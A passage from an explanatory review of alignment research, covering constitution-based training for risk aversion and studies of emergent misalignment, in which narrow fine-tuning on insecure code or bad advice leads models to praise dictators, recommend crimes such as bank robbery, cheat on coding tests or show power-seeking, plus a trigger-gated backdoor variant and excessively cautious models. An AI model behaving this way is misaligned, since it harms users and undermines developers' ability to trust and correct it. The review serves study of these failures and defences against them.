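Character training, the main subject of the study by Dhoot and colleagues, starts from a written description called a constitution. Here it consists of 8 to 13 first-person statements about risk. A frozen copy of the model, the teacher, has the constitution in its system prompt. The student is the same model with a trainable LoRA adapter and no system prompt. The student answers an open-ended question, such as whether to leave a secure job for a 20% raise elsewhere. For each token it writes, the training computes

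log p_student(token) − log p_teacher(token, given the constitution)

and makes the token less likely if the result is positive and more likely if it is negative. The student thus learns to answer as if the constitution were in its prompt. The training used 960 questions from 16 fields, including farming, insurance and research planning. None was a menu of gambles with numerical probabilities, which is the format of the tests.

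The team wrote 12 constitutions by combining three factors. Each had zero, two or four worked examples, split evenly between safe choices and gambles. The statements were either declarative ("I am risk-averse") or procedural, describing steps to follow for a certain kind of decision. Half of the constitutions also listed the utility of several sums, such as −148 for losing $500 and −0.37 for gaining $100. Every constitution included the CARA formula and α = 0.01, so none of these additions was needed to specify the degree of risk aversion.

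The table shows the percentage of cooperative choices over the three levels of stakes, averaged from the published scores of the individual runs.

| | Qwen3.5 9B | Gemma 4 12B | Qwen3.8 27B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 44 | 10 | 19 | 14 |
| No worked examples | 50 | 80 | 33 | 77 |
| Two examples | 48 | 76 | 31 | 61 |
| Four examples | 49 | 76 | 33 | 68 |
| Declarative | 51 | 80 | 34 | 80 |
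| Procedural | 47 | 74 | 30 | 57 |
| Curve not traced | 49 | 80 | 31 | 63 |
| Curve traced | 49 | 74 | 33 | 74 |

Worked examples lowered the score clearly on Gemma 4 31B, slightly on Gemma 4 12B and hardly at all on the Qwen models. On Gemma 4 31B, four examples lowered the score less than two did. Declarative statements did better on all four models, by 23 points on Gemma 4 31B. Tracing the curve raised the score by 11 points on that model but lowered it by six on Gemma 4 12B.

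The effect of the curve is hard to interpret because including it also changed the examples. Constitutions with the curve showed the arithmetic behind each worked choice, while the others gave only the conclusion. On Gemma 4 12B, the curve made little difference on average without examples, but lowered the score by 16 points when there were four. The arithmetic, rather than the curve itself, may have caused that loss.

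### A high score with the wrong degree

The constitution that produced the highest cooperate rate, 91% on Gemma 4 31B, also made the model far too cautious. Dhoot and colleagues gave the trained model 64 offers in which the target agent should accept a favorable gamble, and it accepted none. The original model had accepted all 64, as had the teacher with the constitution in its prompt. When asked what share of a budget to put into a gamble, the trained model typically answered zero without any calculation, whereas the original model had usually put in everything. The correct share ranged from 8% to 69%.

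The cooperate rate couldn't reveal this problem because the stakes tests contain no option that an excessively cautious agent would prefer, so a model that avoids risk no matter what it gives up can get a perfect score. The two best Qwen students had much lower cooperate rates, 54% and 39%, but accepted the favorable gamble in 97% and 98% of the same 64 offers. A developer who chose between these models by cooperate rate alone would pick the one that is worst at judging how much caution is warranted.

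On Gemma 4 12B, the best student accepted 59% of the favorable gambles and its teacher accepted 58%, so the teacher's answers were already too cautious. On Gemma 4 31B, only the student was too cautious, which means part of the teacher's behavior was lost when the student learned from open-ended questions.

The worked gambles were meant to prevent this excess caution, but the 91% model's constitution had none. The team ran the 64 offers only on the best student of each model, so it isn't known whether examples would have helped. All the students took another test, which offers a choice between the option the target agent would pick and the one an agent with α = 0.1 would pick. On Gemma 4 31B, the average score was 68% without examples, 72% with two and 71% with four, which may be a small improvement. On Gemma 4 12B, it fell from 75% without examples to 69% with two and 68% with four. This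 test doesn't measure only excess caution, because a risk-neutral agent would also choose the wrong option on at least one item.

A more direct test would offer the same coin flip against a series of sure amounts and record where the model switches from one to the other. That would give an estimate of α and show whether the model has a stable switching point. Wang, Li and Chen (2025), in *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, similarly fitted several kinds of utility function to models' choices and checked how well each one fit before interpreting it. The test would also need to cover different sums of money, because *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) reports that models' attitudes to risk are inconsistent across stakes. It warns that a trial with $1,000 of investments may not predict how a model would handle someone's retirement savings.

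The training also changed preferences that the constitution didn't mention. On questions about whether to take a smaller reward now or a larger one later, all four models became more likely to choose the immediate reward. The average rate of choosing it rose from 7% to 26% on Gemma 4 31B and from 33% to 72% on Qwen3.8 27B. A CARA agent has no particular reason to be impatient. Perhaps the models associate caution with taking what is available now, since waiting usually involves some risk.

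Control runs show that risk aversion explains only part of this change. One control used a constitution for an unrelated character who looks after a small town's mineral collection. On the two Qwen models, this control accounted for about half of the rise in short-term choices. It had little or no such effect on the Gemma models, but it raised Gemma 4 12B's cooperate rate from 10% to 22%.

Training unrelated to gambling can thus change how cautious a model is, and ordinary alignment training does so too. *AI as Decision-Maker* (Ouyang, Yun and Zheng, 2025), a study of 50 language models, found that training for harmlessness, helpfulness and honesty systematically increased risk aversion. If a developer sets a precise degree of risk aversion and then adds general alignment data, the model may become more risk-averse than intended, even though nothing in the new data contradicts the target.

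### Why the worked examples might have hurt

The loss on Gemma 4 31B is probably real. For every combination of style and curve, the constitution without examples did better than both versions with them. On Gemma 4 12B, it did better in six of the eight such comparisons. But each constitution had only one run, and the runs were unstable. One Gemma 4 31B model with two examples scored 79% after 10 million tokens, 52% after 20 million and 67% at the end.

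One possible cause is that some examples favor a safe choice and others a gamble. A model trained directly on both might settle on something in between if it didn't learn what distinguishes them. Here, only the teachers were given these examples, and the students learned from the teachers' advice. The opposed examples evidently didn't confuse the teachers about gambles, since the teachers' average scores on the stakes tests differed by no more than about two points between zero, two and four examples. The examples may still have made the teachers' advice on open-ended questions less cautious, but nobody has measured this.

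A longer constitution could also reduce the general description's influence on the teacher's answers. But length alone can't explain the loss on Gemma 4 31B, because tracing the curve also lengthened the constitution and raised that model's score.

The advantage of declarative statements suggests another explanation. Dhoot and colleagues argue that "I am risk-averse" is evidence about what kind of character the model is, whereas a procedure belongs to a particular situation. Worked gambles are tied even more closely to a situation, so they might lead the teacher to express its caution mainly when a question resembles a gamble, which few training questions do. This would fit other evidence that models generalize better from reasons than from cases, but it doesn't explain why four examples did less harm than two.

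Surface imitation, in which a model copies the form of its examples without learning the rule behind them, better explains the behavior of the models trained on worked answers. After either SFT or tie training, Qwen3.8 27B put its whole budget into the gamble when the test had no menu, usually in an answer of about nine tokens. The original model also tended to put in everything, so the training had failed to carry over to the new format rather than creating a new mistake. The training did carry over on Gemma 4 12B, where SFT and tie training averaged 85% and 83% over four tests that changed the format, ahead of the best character-trained student at 77%. The character-trained students never saw the test format during training, so they can't have memorized it.

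Training length had a larger effect than most details of the constitutions. The Gemma models changed little over the first 2 million tokens, and the best Gemma 4 12B student then jumped from 20% to 83% between 4 and 8 million tokens. On Gemma 4 31B, average scores were still rising at the end of training, and rose faster over the final stretch with examples than without. Stopping too early could account for some of the loss. However, the final gap between student and teacher on the training questions was almost the same with zero, two or four examples, so slower imitation is an unlikely cause.

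More training probably wouldn't have raised the Qwen models' benchmark scores. Every version of Qwen3.5 9B peaked after 1 or 2 million tokens and then declined. The scores may also understate what the models learned, because the benchmark's instructions were to think briefly and not explain calculations, while the constitution required them to write out every calculation. On the four tests that changed the format and dropped those instructions, the best Qwen models averaged 90% and 95% after training, up from 55% and 28% before.

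Replacing the balanced examples with two cautious ones would test whether the cooperate rate fell because the examples opposed each other. If the rate still fell, averaging could not be the cause. If it rose, the developer would also need to test the model on the 64 favorable gambles, since a model that had just become more cautious overall would produce the same rise.

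## How narrow data produces broad behavior

Dhoot and colleagues trained models to be cautious with money, and the models also became more impatient, although their constitutions contained nothing about waiting. Narrow training can have much larger side effects than this because the loss doesn't limit changes to the training task.

### The insecure-code experiment

Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues described the best-known case in early 2025, and *Nature* published a version of their study in 2026. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for Python code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw, without being asked to and without mentioning it. Afterward, the model sometimes praised dictators or recommended crimes when answering questions unrelated to programming. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

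How often emergent misalignment appears depends heavily on the questions. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, puts the original rate at 20% on eight questions the researchers had selected and 6% on a set of 48 they had fixed in advance. The often-quoted 20% therefore applies only to the eight selected questions.

*Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes two comparison models that helped narrow down the cause. One was trained on secure code and the other on insecure code that the user had requested for an educational purpose, and neither showed the effect. The educational examples contain almost the same code as the original insecure examples, so the code alone can't explain the result. The two sets differ in the kind of assistant that would write them. An assistant that supplies flawed code for a security class is being helpful, but one that slips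 flaws into ordinary work is careless or malicious.

In another version, the insecure code appeared only when the prompt contained a trigger. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) notes that the resulting model was misaligned only when the trigger was present.

Training on bad data other than code can also cause broad misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) repeated the insecure-code experiment at OpenAI and also trained GPT-4o on 6,000 pieces of incorrect advice in each of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. The incorrect advice caused more misalignment than the insecure code did, while correct advice caused none. When a user needed money quickly, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

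The educational control did not reduce misalignment in a smaller model. Nadaf fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on the original datasets. After training on insecure code, 1.8% to 5.2% of its answers were misaligned, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% after training on the educational version. Emergent misalignment is weak in that model, so these low rates don't overturn the GPT-4o result, but they are a reason not to base the whole explanation on that one control.

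### Old names for birds

The narrow data doesn't have to be harmful. Betley, Cocola and colleagues, in *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on just 208 examples. In each one, the user asks for the name of a bird species, and the assistant gives a nineteenth-century name that people no longer use.

The model then behaved as if it were in the nineteenth century, even in conversations unrelated to birds. It cited the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention and gave the number of US states as 38. A reviewer checking the 208 examples for harmful content would have had no reason to remove any of them.

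### Why a broad change can be the cheaper fit

The bird examples fit at least two rules: "answer like someone from the nineteenth century" and "answer like someone from the nineteenth century when the subject is birds". In Bayesian terms, the odds between the broad and the narrow rule after training are

P(broad | data) / P(narrow | data) = [P(data | broad) / P(data | narrow)] × [P(broad) / P(narrow)]

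A model trained to give nineteenth-century bird names could learn to speak like someone from that century all the time (the broad rule) or only when asked to name a bird (the narrow rule). Both rules predict the same answers to the training questions, so the likelihood ratio is 1 however many examples there are, and only the prior odds can favor one rule over the other. Betley and colleagues suggest that the prior odds favor the broad rule because pretraining text includes many nineteenth-century speakers, but none who follow the narrow rule.

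Fine-tuning is at best a rough approximation to Bayesian inference. A model with two weights shows how ordinary gradient descent could reach the same result. Let the tendency to answer in a nineteenth-century way be

3w₁ + w₂ for questions about birds

3w₁ for all other questions

The weight w₁ controls a persona that the model already has, so a small change to it has a large effect on every subject. The weight w₂ represents a new rule that applies only to birds. Training aims for a tendency of 1 on bird questions. The narrow solution is (0, 1), but gradient descent starting from (0, 0) changes w₁ three times as fast as w₂ and stops at (0.3, 0.1). Those weights also fit the bird questions exactly and are less than a third as far from the starting point, but they leave a tendency of 0.9 on every other subject.

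In this toy example, adding other questions with ordinary modern answers would move the weights to (0, 1). Without such questions, nothing in training favors the narrow solution.

Some evidence suggests that real models behave similarly. Turner and colleagues, whose result Betley and colleagues cite, trained models on malicious medical advice. For the same fit to the training data, narrow misalignment required larger weights than broad misalignment. Later research, which *Follow the Gradient* summarizes, found that the broad solution was also more stable and had a lower loss. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid the broad solution by changing the training schedule. None of their strong runs combined better alignment on other subjects with a similar or lower training loss. A schedule that does so may still exist, but the narrow solution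 is evidently not easy to find by accident.

A small change to a model's weights can shift its persona, but it also disturbs what the model learned before. Nadaf measured how sharply the loss curves as the weights move in directions associated with the persona, and found about seven times the curvature of random directions. In the toy model, too, the broad change takes little movement because small movements have large effects.

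### The features that change

This explanation assumes that the model already represents suitable personas. Wang and colleagues looked for them with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activations into a few features from a very large set. Each feature is a direction in the activations, and researchers can often guess its meaning from the texts that activate it most strongly.

They trained the autoencoder on some of GPT-4o's pretraining data and obtained 2.1 million features. They measured how much each feature's average activity on the test questions rose after fine-tuning on bad data, and kept the 1,000 with the largest increases. To test which of these affected behavior, they added each feature's direction to the original GPT-4o's activations and checked whether the model's answers became misaligned. They kept the ten features with the strongest effects.

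The most powerful feature was one the researchers named "toxic persona". It is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters and on jailbreaks that ask the model to play a character. Several other features involve sarcasm, including long passages of deliberately terrible advice. Adding the toxic persona direction made the original model misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. The researchers kept the strength of these interventions low enough that no more than 10% of answers were incoherent. The change in the toxic persona feature's activation also separated every misaligned model in the comparison from every aligned one.

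According to Wang and colleagues, fine-tuning on bad advice makes such personas more active because activating them makes the bad advice more probable, which lowers the loss. The personas' other traits then appear as well. Their reinforcement learning experiments support this explanation. A score for each answer carries far less information than a written example, yet rewarding incorrect answers also led to broad misalignment, which suggests that the model was drawing on something it had already learned. Some of the models trained this way mentioned a "bad boy persona" in their reasoning.

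The change was less unified than the word "persona" implies. Steering with the toxic feature increased illegal recommendations but not factual errors, while steering with a sarcasm feature did increase factual errors. Models trained on insecure code were more likely to express a desire for control, whereas those trained on bad advice more often gave harmful advice. No fine-tuned model had the same mix of bad behaviors that steering with any single feature produced.

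In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found features similar to GPT-4o's in four open-weight models, where steering with a single feature raised misalignment to as much as 62%. They searched a million web documents for text related to these features and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination. The search shows what kind of text the features respond to, but not whether a model trained without such stories would be immune.

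Nadaf tried to identify the relevant directions before any fine-tuning. He ran a Qwen2.5 model on the same response twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as reckless and once after a prompt describing the speaker as cautious. The differences in activations gave a small set of persona directions, which were similar across four subjects. Adding these directions to the original model raised misalignment from zero to 45.4%. Removing them from the activations throughout fine-tuning on bad data reduced misalignment from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions made almost no difference.

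However, removing the persona directions also stopped the model from learning the bad behavior on the training subject, so the experiment doesn't show that a developer could keep the narrow behavior while blocking its spread. Removing the directions after fine-tuning was much less effective and eliminated only about a third of the misalignment.

Nadaf kept the total amount of bad data fixed and found that spreading it over four subjects gave a misalignment rate of 26.9%, compared with an average of 15.4% for single subjects. That difference could be due to chance. Harmless data spread the same way gave a rate of 1.0%, so the variety of subjects did not cause the misalignment.

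### When a behavior stays in its training context

Some behaviors stay in the context where the developer trained them, as the insecure code tied to a trigger did. Zhao and colleagues explain the difference with the Persona Hierarchy Model. In their account, a default persona, the assistant that appears when the prompt gives no special instructions, influences the model in every context, and other prompts add local personas to it. The effects of training spread widely if it changes the default persona, but stay local if it changes only a local persona.

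Zhao and colleagues trained models to mention goblins, reason briefly, agree with users' incorrect solutions or cheat on coding tests, each under 15 different system prompts. The goblin behavior comes from a real case in which OpenAI rewarded metaphors about creatures under a "nerdy" persona prompt, and its chatbot began to mention goblins in unrelated conversations.

The correlation between persona distance and narrowness doesn't show that distance causes the narrowness, so they also changed the distance. They first used ordinary web text to train a model to answer under a "playful mentor" prompt as it would with no system prompt. Then they taught it to cheat on coding tests under the same prompt. Without the first step, cheating was 18.5 points more common under the training prompt than under others. Adding that step eliminated the gap. Moving the playful mentor toward other characters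 also narrowed the gap, but less.

An earlier fine-tuning run can accidentally make a later behavior spread further. One model was fine-tuned on goblins with no system prompt, then learned under a different prompt to agree with incorrect solutions. The earlier run reduced the narrowness of this agreement from 20.7 to 7.4 points, although the two behaviors are unrelated. Testing how far a behavior spreads in a fresh model may therefore not show how far it will spread in one that has already had other fine-tuning.

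To keep a behavior local, Zhao and colleagues add a penalty to the loss:

L = L_task(training prompt) + D(original model, trained model; default prompt)

where D measures how far the model's answers under the default prompt have moved from those of the original. The model can change under the training prompt but pays for changing elsewhere. The table shows the percentage of responses with the trained behavior after SFT under "You are a helpful assistant".

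| Model and behavior | Training prompt, no penalty | Other prompts, no penalty | Training prompt, penalty | Other prompts, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, goblins | 56.0 | 39.4 | 61.0 | 4.5 |
| Qwen3 4B, cheating | 69.0 | 69.5 | 74.2 | 10.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, goblins | 60.1 | 50.5 | 64.0 | 6.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, cheating | 87.9 | 87.1 | 86.7 | 24.5 |

The penalty greatly reduced the spread without weakening the behavior in its own context, except for a drop of about one point in the last row. Mixing in the original model's own answers under the default prompt worked about as well.

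A similar penalty cut cheating from 42–55% to at most 0.2% in reinforcement learning on coding problems with a faulty grader. The penalty suppressed cheating there even under the training prompt, perhaps because the model has to find a cheat before the grader can reward it, and the penalty made the model less likely to find one.

All these contexts were fixed system prompts. Zhao and colleagues leave open whether distance from the default persona matters in the same way when a context develops over a long conversation or comes from a document. They present the distance as a guide to which of several contexts will confine a behavior best, not as an estimate of how far the behavior will spread.

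### Estimating the spread from the training subject

Once a developer has measured a few models, the rate on the training subject can give a fairly good estimate of the rate elsewhere. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* converts each rate to a z-score, its position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% about −1. Write z for this conversion. The relationship is then close to a straight line:

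z(rate on another subject) ≈ α + β × z(rate on the training subject)

Suppose α is −0.8. The table shows the rates on the other subject for two slopes. These figures are invented.

| Rate on the training subject | Rate elsewhere, β = 0.6 | Rate elsewhere, β = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6% | 12% |
| 50% | 21% | 21% |
| 90% | 49% | 34% |

The study trained five models from four families to give unsafe advice or to flatter users excessively. For each pair of subjects, such as medicine and do-it-yourself repairs, it compared how much of the behavior appeared on the training subject and on the other subject. When training updated all layers, models of different sizes and families fell near the same line. Changing the learning rate or the length of training mostly moved a model along that line, so a developer who reduces either to limit the spread to other subjects will usually get less of the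 behavior on the training subject too.

In the largest Qwen model, LoRA and weight decay, a common method of keeping weights small, had little effect on the slope, each changing it by at most 0.13. Updating only a few layers had more effect. For unsafe advice that spread from medicine to repairs, the slope was 0.63 when training updated the first three layers and 0.37 when it updated the last three. As the invented figures show, a shallower slope helps most when the model has learned the behavior well. If α stays the same, a shallower slope can even increase the spread at low rates.

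Flattery was different. It spread to other subjects almost completely, whichever layers the training updated.

The lines are useful, but they don't fit every behavior and model equally well. When the researchers predicted one model's results from those of the others, their predictions explained a median of 94% of the variation for flattery but only 67% for unsafe advice. For unsafe advice that spread from extreme sports to medicine, one OLMo model had a slope of 0.16, while the others ranged from 0.39 to 0.66. A developer also has to test the second subject before fitting a line for it, so the method can't detect spread to a subject that nobody thought to test.

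### Good examples that cause harm in another context

That limitation matters because bad behavior can appear in one place and almost nowhere else. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) found such cases after training models only on responses that were appropriate in the context where they were given, an effect they call context confusion.

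They built three datasets of about 1,000 examples each. In the first, the assistant selects animals by sex for breeding, which is normal in farming, and the test questions are about equal treatment of men and women. In the second, it recommends keeping or sharing research data, and the test questions are about private data, such as that of an app's users. The third contains factual descriptions of dangerous acts, such as animals jumping from cliffs, and the test questions are about human safety. A judge model checked the training examples, and they removed those it flagged as misaligned, generally less than 1%.

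The table shows the percentage of misaligned answers before and after fine-tuning on the matching dataset.

| Test questions | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 8B | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender equality | 0.6 → 34.4 | 1.6 → 29.2 | 3.0 → 43.6 | 3.4 → 51.1 |
| Privacy | 1.0 → 11.9 | 0.2 → 15.3 | 2.4 → 31.2 | 2.2 → 28.2 |
| Physical safety | 6.9 → 18.3 | 6.3 → 17.0 | 25.8 → 31.4 | 20.9 → 27.2 |

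The small rise on physical safety for the Llama models probably understates the effect of the training, because it is measured against the original model. Training Llama 3 8B on either of the other two datasets lowered its rate to between 10% and 12%, so the 27.2% is more than double the rate after other fine-tuning of the same kind.

None of the fine-tuned models gave misaligned answers more than 2% of the time on the eight questions from the insecure-code study. A developer who tested only with those questions would have considered all the models safe.

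Narrow data seems to produce broad behavior because the models represent the training and test questions similarly. "Which animals should we keep?" and "Which applicants should we hire?" have similar structures, so a weight change that shifts the answer to one also shifts the answer to the other. Rewording the test questions reduced the effect but didn't remove it, so shared vocabulary is only part of the reason.

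Bakman and colleagues then made the two kinds of question less similar inside the model during fine-tuning by subtracting the average activations of the test questions from those of the training questions. Misalignment fell substantially in most cases. The models also learned the training responses somewhat less well, with an average loss of 1.32 compared with 0.94 after ordinary fine-tuning, which could explain part of the fall in misalignment.

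General safety training data didn't reliably help, even when there was four times as much of it as original data, but 50 aligned examples about privacy were enough to return the privacy models to their original rates. However, it is hard to know in advance that the problem will be with privacy.

Ordinary questions about hiring or privacy would probably cause fewer failures than these rates suggest, because the model that wrote the datasets produced each test question as a counterpart to a training example. But the effect also appeared with existing data. The researchers searched Dolly, a public instruction dataset, and selected 391 examples in which the assistant compares options and chooses among them, such as naming the vehicles to avoid if a flat tire would be a problem. Training on these examples raised misalignment on questions about fairness between groups more than training on 391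 random Dolly examples did.

### Fidelity and overextension

Dilution and forgetting lower fidelity by making a behavior too rare where the developer wants it, while context confusion does so by making the behavior appear where it doesn't belong. Even if a model's breeding advice is perfect on every question about livestock, the model has missed its target if it also selects job applicants by sex.

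The lock assistant should explain how to drill out a jammed filing cabinet lock when the cabinet belongs to the user, but not when it belongs to a colleague. Training on a thousand correct examples for owners could make the model give the same explanation to someone who wants to read a colleague's files. Testing only on owners' requests would show an improvement and miss this error. The developer also needs to test requests that are structured like the training examples but call for a different response, because context confusion is most likely on those requests.

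### What the persona account leaves open

Context confusion is hard to explain as a change of character. Bakman and colleagues found that the directions associated with misalignment in their three datasets were nearly at right angles to one another, so the models hadn't learned one general disposition to behave badly. A habit of selecting or sharing that carries over to similar questions is enough to explain the results.

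Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that emergent misalignment depends largely on how similar a question is to the training data. They measured how far each of 822 questions was from the training data in the original model's activations, then scored the fine-tuned model's answers for harmfulness. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, closer questions got more harmful answers, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harm. Before fine-tuning, the correlation was close to zero.

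If fine-tuning simply switched the model to an evil character, distance from the training data should matter much less. In four models, Li and colleagues compared training on insecure code with a system prompt that told the model to be evil. The average correlation with distance was −0.75 after training and −0.08 with the prompt. Correlations with the prompt ranged from −0.66 to 0.69, so there is no typical pattern for a prompted character. A persona that becomes active more readily near the training data would also produce a strong correlation with distance. The results are therefore strong evidence against a complete switch of character, but weaker evidence against the claim that persona features contribute.

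Other results are harder to reconcile with a single shared persona. When Li and colleagues rewrote the same content in a different format, such as medical advice in the form of computer code, misalignment fell by about half on average. They also took the direction associated with misalignment in a model trained on insecure code and removed it from a model trained on bad medical advice. The second model's misalignment rose from 4.5% to 15.3%. Wang and colleagues had found the same toxic feature in GPT-4o models trained on code and on advice, so whether different datasets act through the same direction may depend on the model or on how researchers look for the direction.

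Small details can matter more than either explanation suggests. Adding random tokens to the end of a question changed the average harmfulness of the answers by 52 to 74 points on a 100-point scale, depending on the model. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes an experiment in which a few good examples seemed to remove misalignment almost immediately. Most of that effect disappeared when the researchers evened out response lengths.

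The misalignment rate may combine several different changes. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that the rate can shift substantially when a different judge scores the same answers, and that it doesn't separate misalignment from a general loss of ability. The paper's benchmark therefore tracks eight kinds of bad behavior separately and compares each harmful dataset with a matched harmless one. The paper describes the reason for such broad generalization as still contested.

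The persona account is also much better at explaining results than at predicting them. Betley and colleagues describe their explanation of the bird experiment as post hoc and offer no general theory of which datasets will have such effects. The 208 old bird names fit a modern collector of antique bird guides as well as they fit a nineteenth-century speaker, and the collector would know the current number of U.S. states.

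## What benign data does to unwanted broad behavior

Developers can often reduce emergent misalignment by adding benign data, meaning correct or harmless examples, during or after fine-tuning on harmful data. Dilution and forgetting help here because they weaken an unwanted behavior. But if the misalignment rate is low afterward, the behavior may be gone, or it may now appear only in contexts the test doesn't cover.

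### How much harmful data it takes

Wang and colleagues trained GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples and varied the share of bad answers. With subtly incorrect health advice, misalignment appeared once 25% of the answers were bad; with insecure code, it appeared at 75%. In both subjects, the toxic persona feature was already substantially more active at 5% bad data, when the misalignment score was still zero.

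Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, also fine-tuned GPT-4o but put the threshold for health advice far higher, above 75% incorrect data. One possible reason is that they tested each model at temperature 0, which always selects the most probable next token and so would miss misalignment that appears in one answer out of twenty. The paper also contradicts itself about the harm from smaller shares of incorrect data, so it doesn't establish where the threshold lies.

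*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) traced the curve in more detail. Each of 6,000 medical questions had a correct answer and a subtly harmful one, and only the share of harmful answers changed, from 0% to 100%, including 1% and 99%. The main test measured how often a model turns down chances to gain more resources, access or autonomy than its task needs. Kaplan tested Qwen3.5 9B both with and without reasoning before it answered.

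The first three rows show how many percentage points the rate of aligned answers fell, compared with a model trained only on correct advice. The last row shows how far Qwen's activations moved along a direction associated with power-seeking, as a percentage of the movement with all-harmful data.

| Harmful share | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reasoning on | 0.0 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 8.7 | 12.1 |
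| Qwen, reasoning off | 4.7 | 15.0 | 30.4 | 36.1 | 42.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, which has no reasoning phase | not tested | not tested | 18.6 | 26.5 | 30.6 |
| Qwen, internal reading | 20 | 49 | 71 | 94 | 100 |

With reasoning on, the curve is flat up to 75% and bends somewhere before 90%. With reasoning off, the same models get steadily worse, with no obvious bend. The drop at 25% is within the noise, so the first clear effect is at 50%. The internal reading was unchanged at 7.5%. It rose to 20 at 25% harmful data, which is only slightly larger than the difference of 16 between two runs that differed only in random seed.

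When the training data was three-quarters harmful, allowing the model just 256 tokens of reasoning masked about four-fifths of the drop, so a developer who tested only with reasoning on would conclude that the model tolerates that share. Misaligned reasoning followed by an aligned answer made up less than 2% of replies, so as far as Kaplan could tell, the model was not hiding bad intentions. One explanation is that the training examples contained no reasoning and so mainly changed how the model answers without reasoning. Another is that reasoning gives the original safety training a chance to take effect.

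Most shares had only one training run, so the exact position of the bend is uncertain, although the runs at 90%, 95% and 99% agree. The internal reading also needs careful interpretation, because the shift from training on correct advice alone was about twice the further shift from harmful advice, yet it did not make the model's behavior any less aligned.

Harmful examples also differ in how much misalignment they cause, which a dose curve doesn't show. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports that training on one selected 5% of the harmful data led to a misalignment rate of up to 60%, while a different 5% led to 20%.

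### Recovery after a few hundred examples

Fine-tuning on benign data after the harmful run can suppress misalignment very quickly. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned their insecure-code model on secure code, and after 35 steps, or about 120 examples, only one ambiguous answer still counted as misaligned. They report in their summary that 200 examples fully suppressed the misalignment. Correct health advice worked almost as well, leaving a misalignment rate of 0.5% after the same number of steps.

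Retraining on health advice mostly stopped the spread to other subjects, but it left the model more likely to write insecure code than retraining on secure code did. On a broader set of bad behaviors, some rates were still above their original level after 180 steps.

The recovery may also be less durable than it looks. In *An Emergent Mirage*, realignment took only about 40 examples and seemed to protect the model against a second round of risky advice, but that protection also disappeared once the researchers matched response lengths.

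Other kinds of misalignment are harder to reverse. *The Art of (Mis)alignment* (2026) covers models that researchers had deliberately made unsafe. Most fine-tuning methods had limited success in making Gemma 2 safe again. In Llama 3.1, one combination of methods lowered the average usefulness score from 77.5 to 55.8.

### Benign data as a defense during training

A company that lets customers fine-tune its models could add benign data to every run as a precaution. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues tested this in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2026), using four harmful datasets: insecure code and bad legal, medical and security advice. They interleaved harmless examples from a public instruction dataset, equal to between 1% and 50% of the original data.

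They chose these examples either at random or by a score:

score = (loss under misaligned models − loss under the aligned model) / (loss under the aligned model + ε)

The small constant ε prevents extreme scores when the aligned model's loss is tiny. An example scores highly if its answer has low loss under the aligned model and high loss under the misaligned models. None of the misaligned models used for scoring had been trained on the dataset under test. Many of the top-scoring answers were refusals. The team filtered these out because training on them made the models less coherent.

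The table shows percentages of answers to general questions from Qwen2.5 7B, averaged over the four datasets from the published scores.

| Benign data added | Misaligned, random | Misaligned, selected | Incoherent, random | Incoherent, selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8 | 18.8 | 18.1 | 18.1 |
| 1% | 10.1 | 9.6 | 12.1 | 11.9 |
| 5% | 2.2 | 1.0 | 18.5 | 13.4 |
| 20% | 1.2 | 0.5 | 29.6 | 12.8 |
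| 50% | 0.4 | 0.2 | 26.4 | 13.4 |

Most of the reduction in misalignment came with the first 5% of benign data. Selecting the benign data lowered misalignment a little further, but its main advantage was keeping answers coherent as the amount of that data grew. Random prompts answered by the original model also kept coherence from getting worse.

In the 32-billion-parameter version, 5% benign data cut misalignment from 30% to about 5%, and 50% benign data cut it to 1% or less. Selection mattered less in this version at the 5% level, where random examples did slightly better than selected ones on two of the four datasets. All these figures come from single runs.

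Adding benign data hardly affected performance on the intended task. In this experiment the customer's task was the harmful one, and the 7-billion-parameter model gave bad answers on the training subject 35% to 36% of the time at every amount of benign data, compared with 36% without any. Adding 5% benign data also made little difference on harmless tasks. Models answered 40% to 42% of reading questions in Faroese correctly, about the same as after ordinary fine-tuning, and they learned arithmetic with the plus and times signs swapped about as well or better.

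Kaczér and colleagues' penalty for departing from the original model interfered much more with learning. It halved the bad behavior on the code data, but it prevented the model from learning the swapped arithmetic at all. They applied the penalty to the training examples themselves, where the model was supposed to change. The penalty that Zhao and colleagues used caused almost no such interference, but it applied only under the default prompt.

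Interleaving left the harmful behavior intact on the subject it was trained on and almost eliminated it on general questions. Prompts that fall between these two categories are a harder test of the method.

### Misalignment that needs a cue

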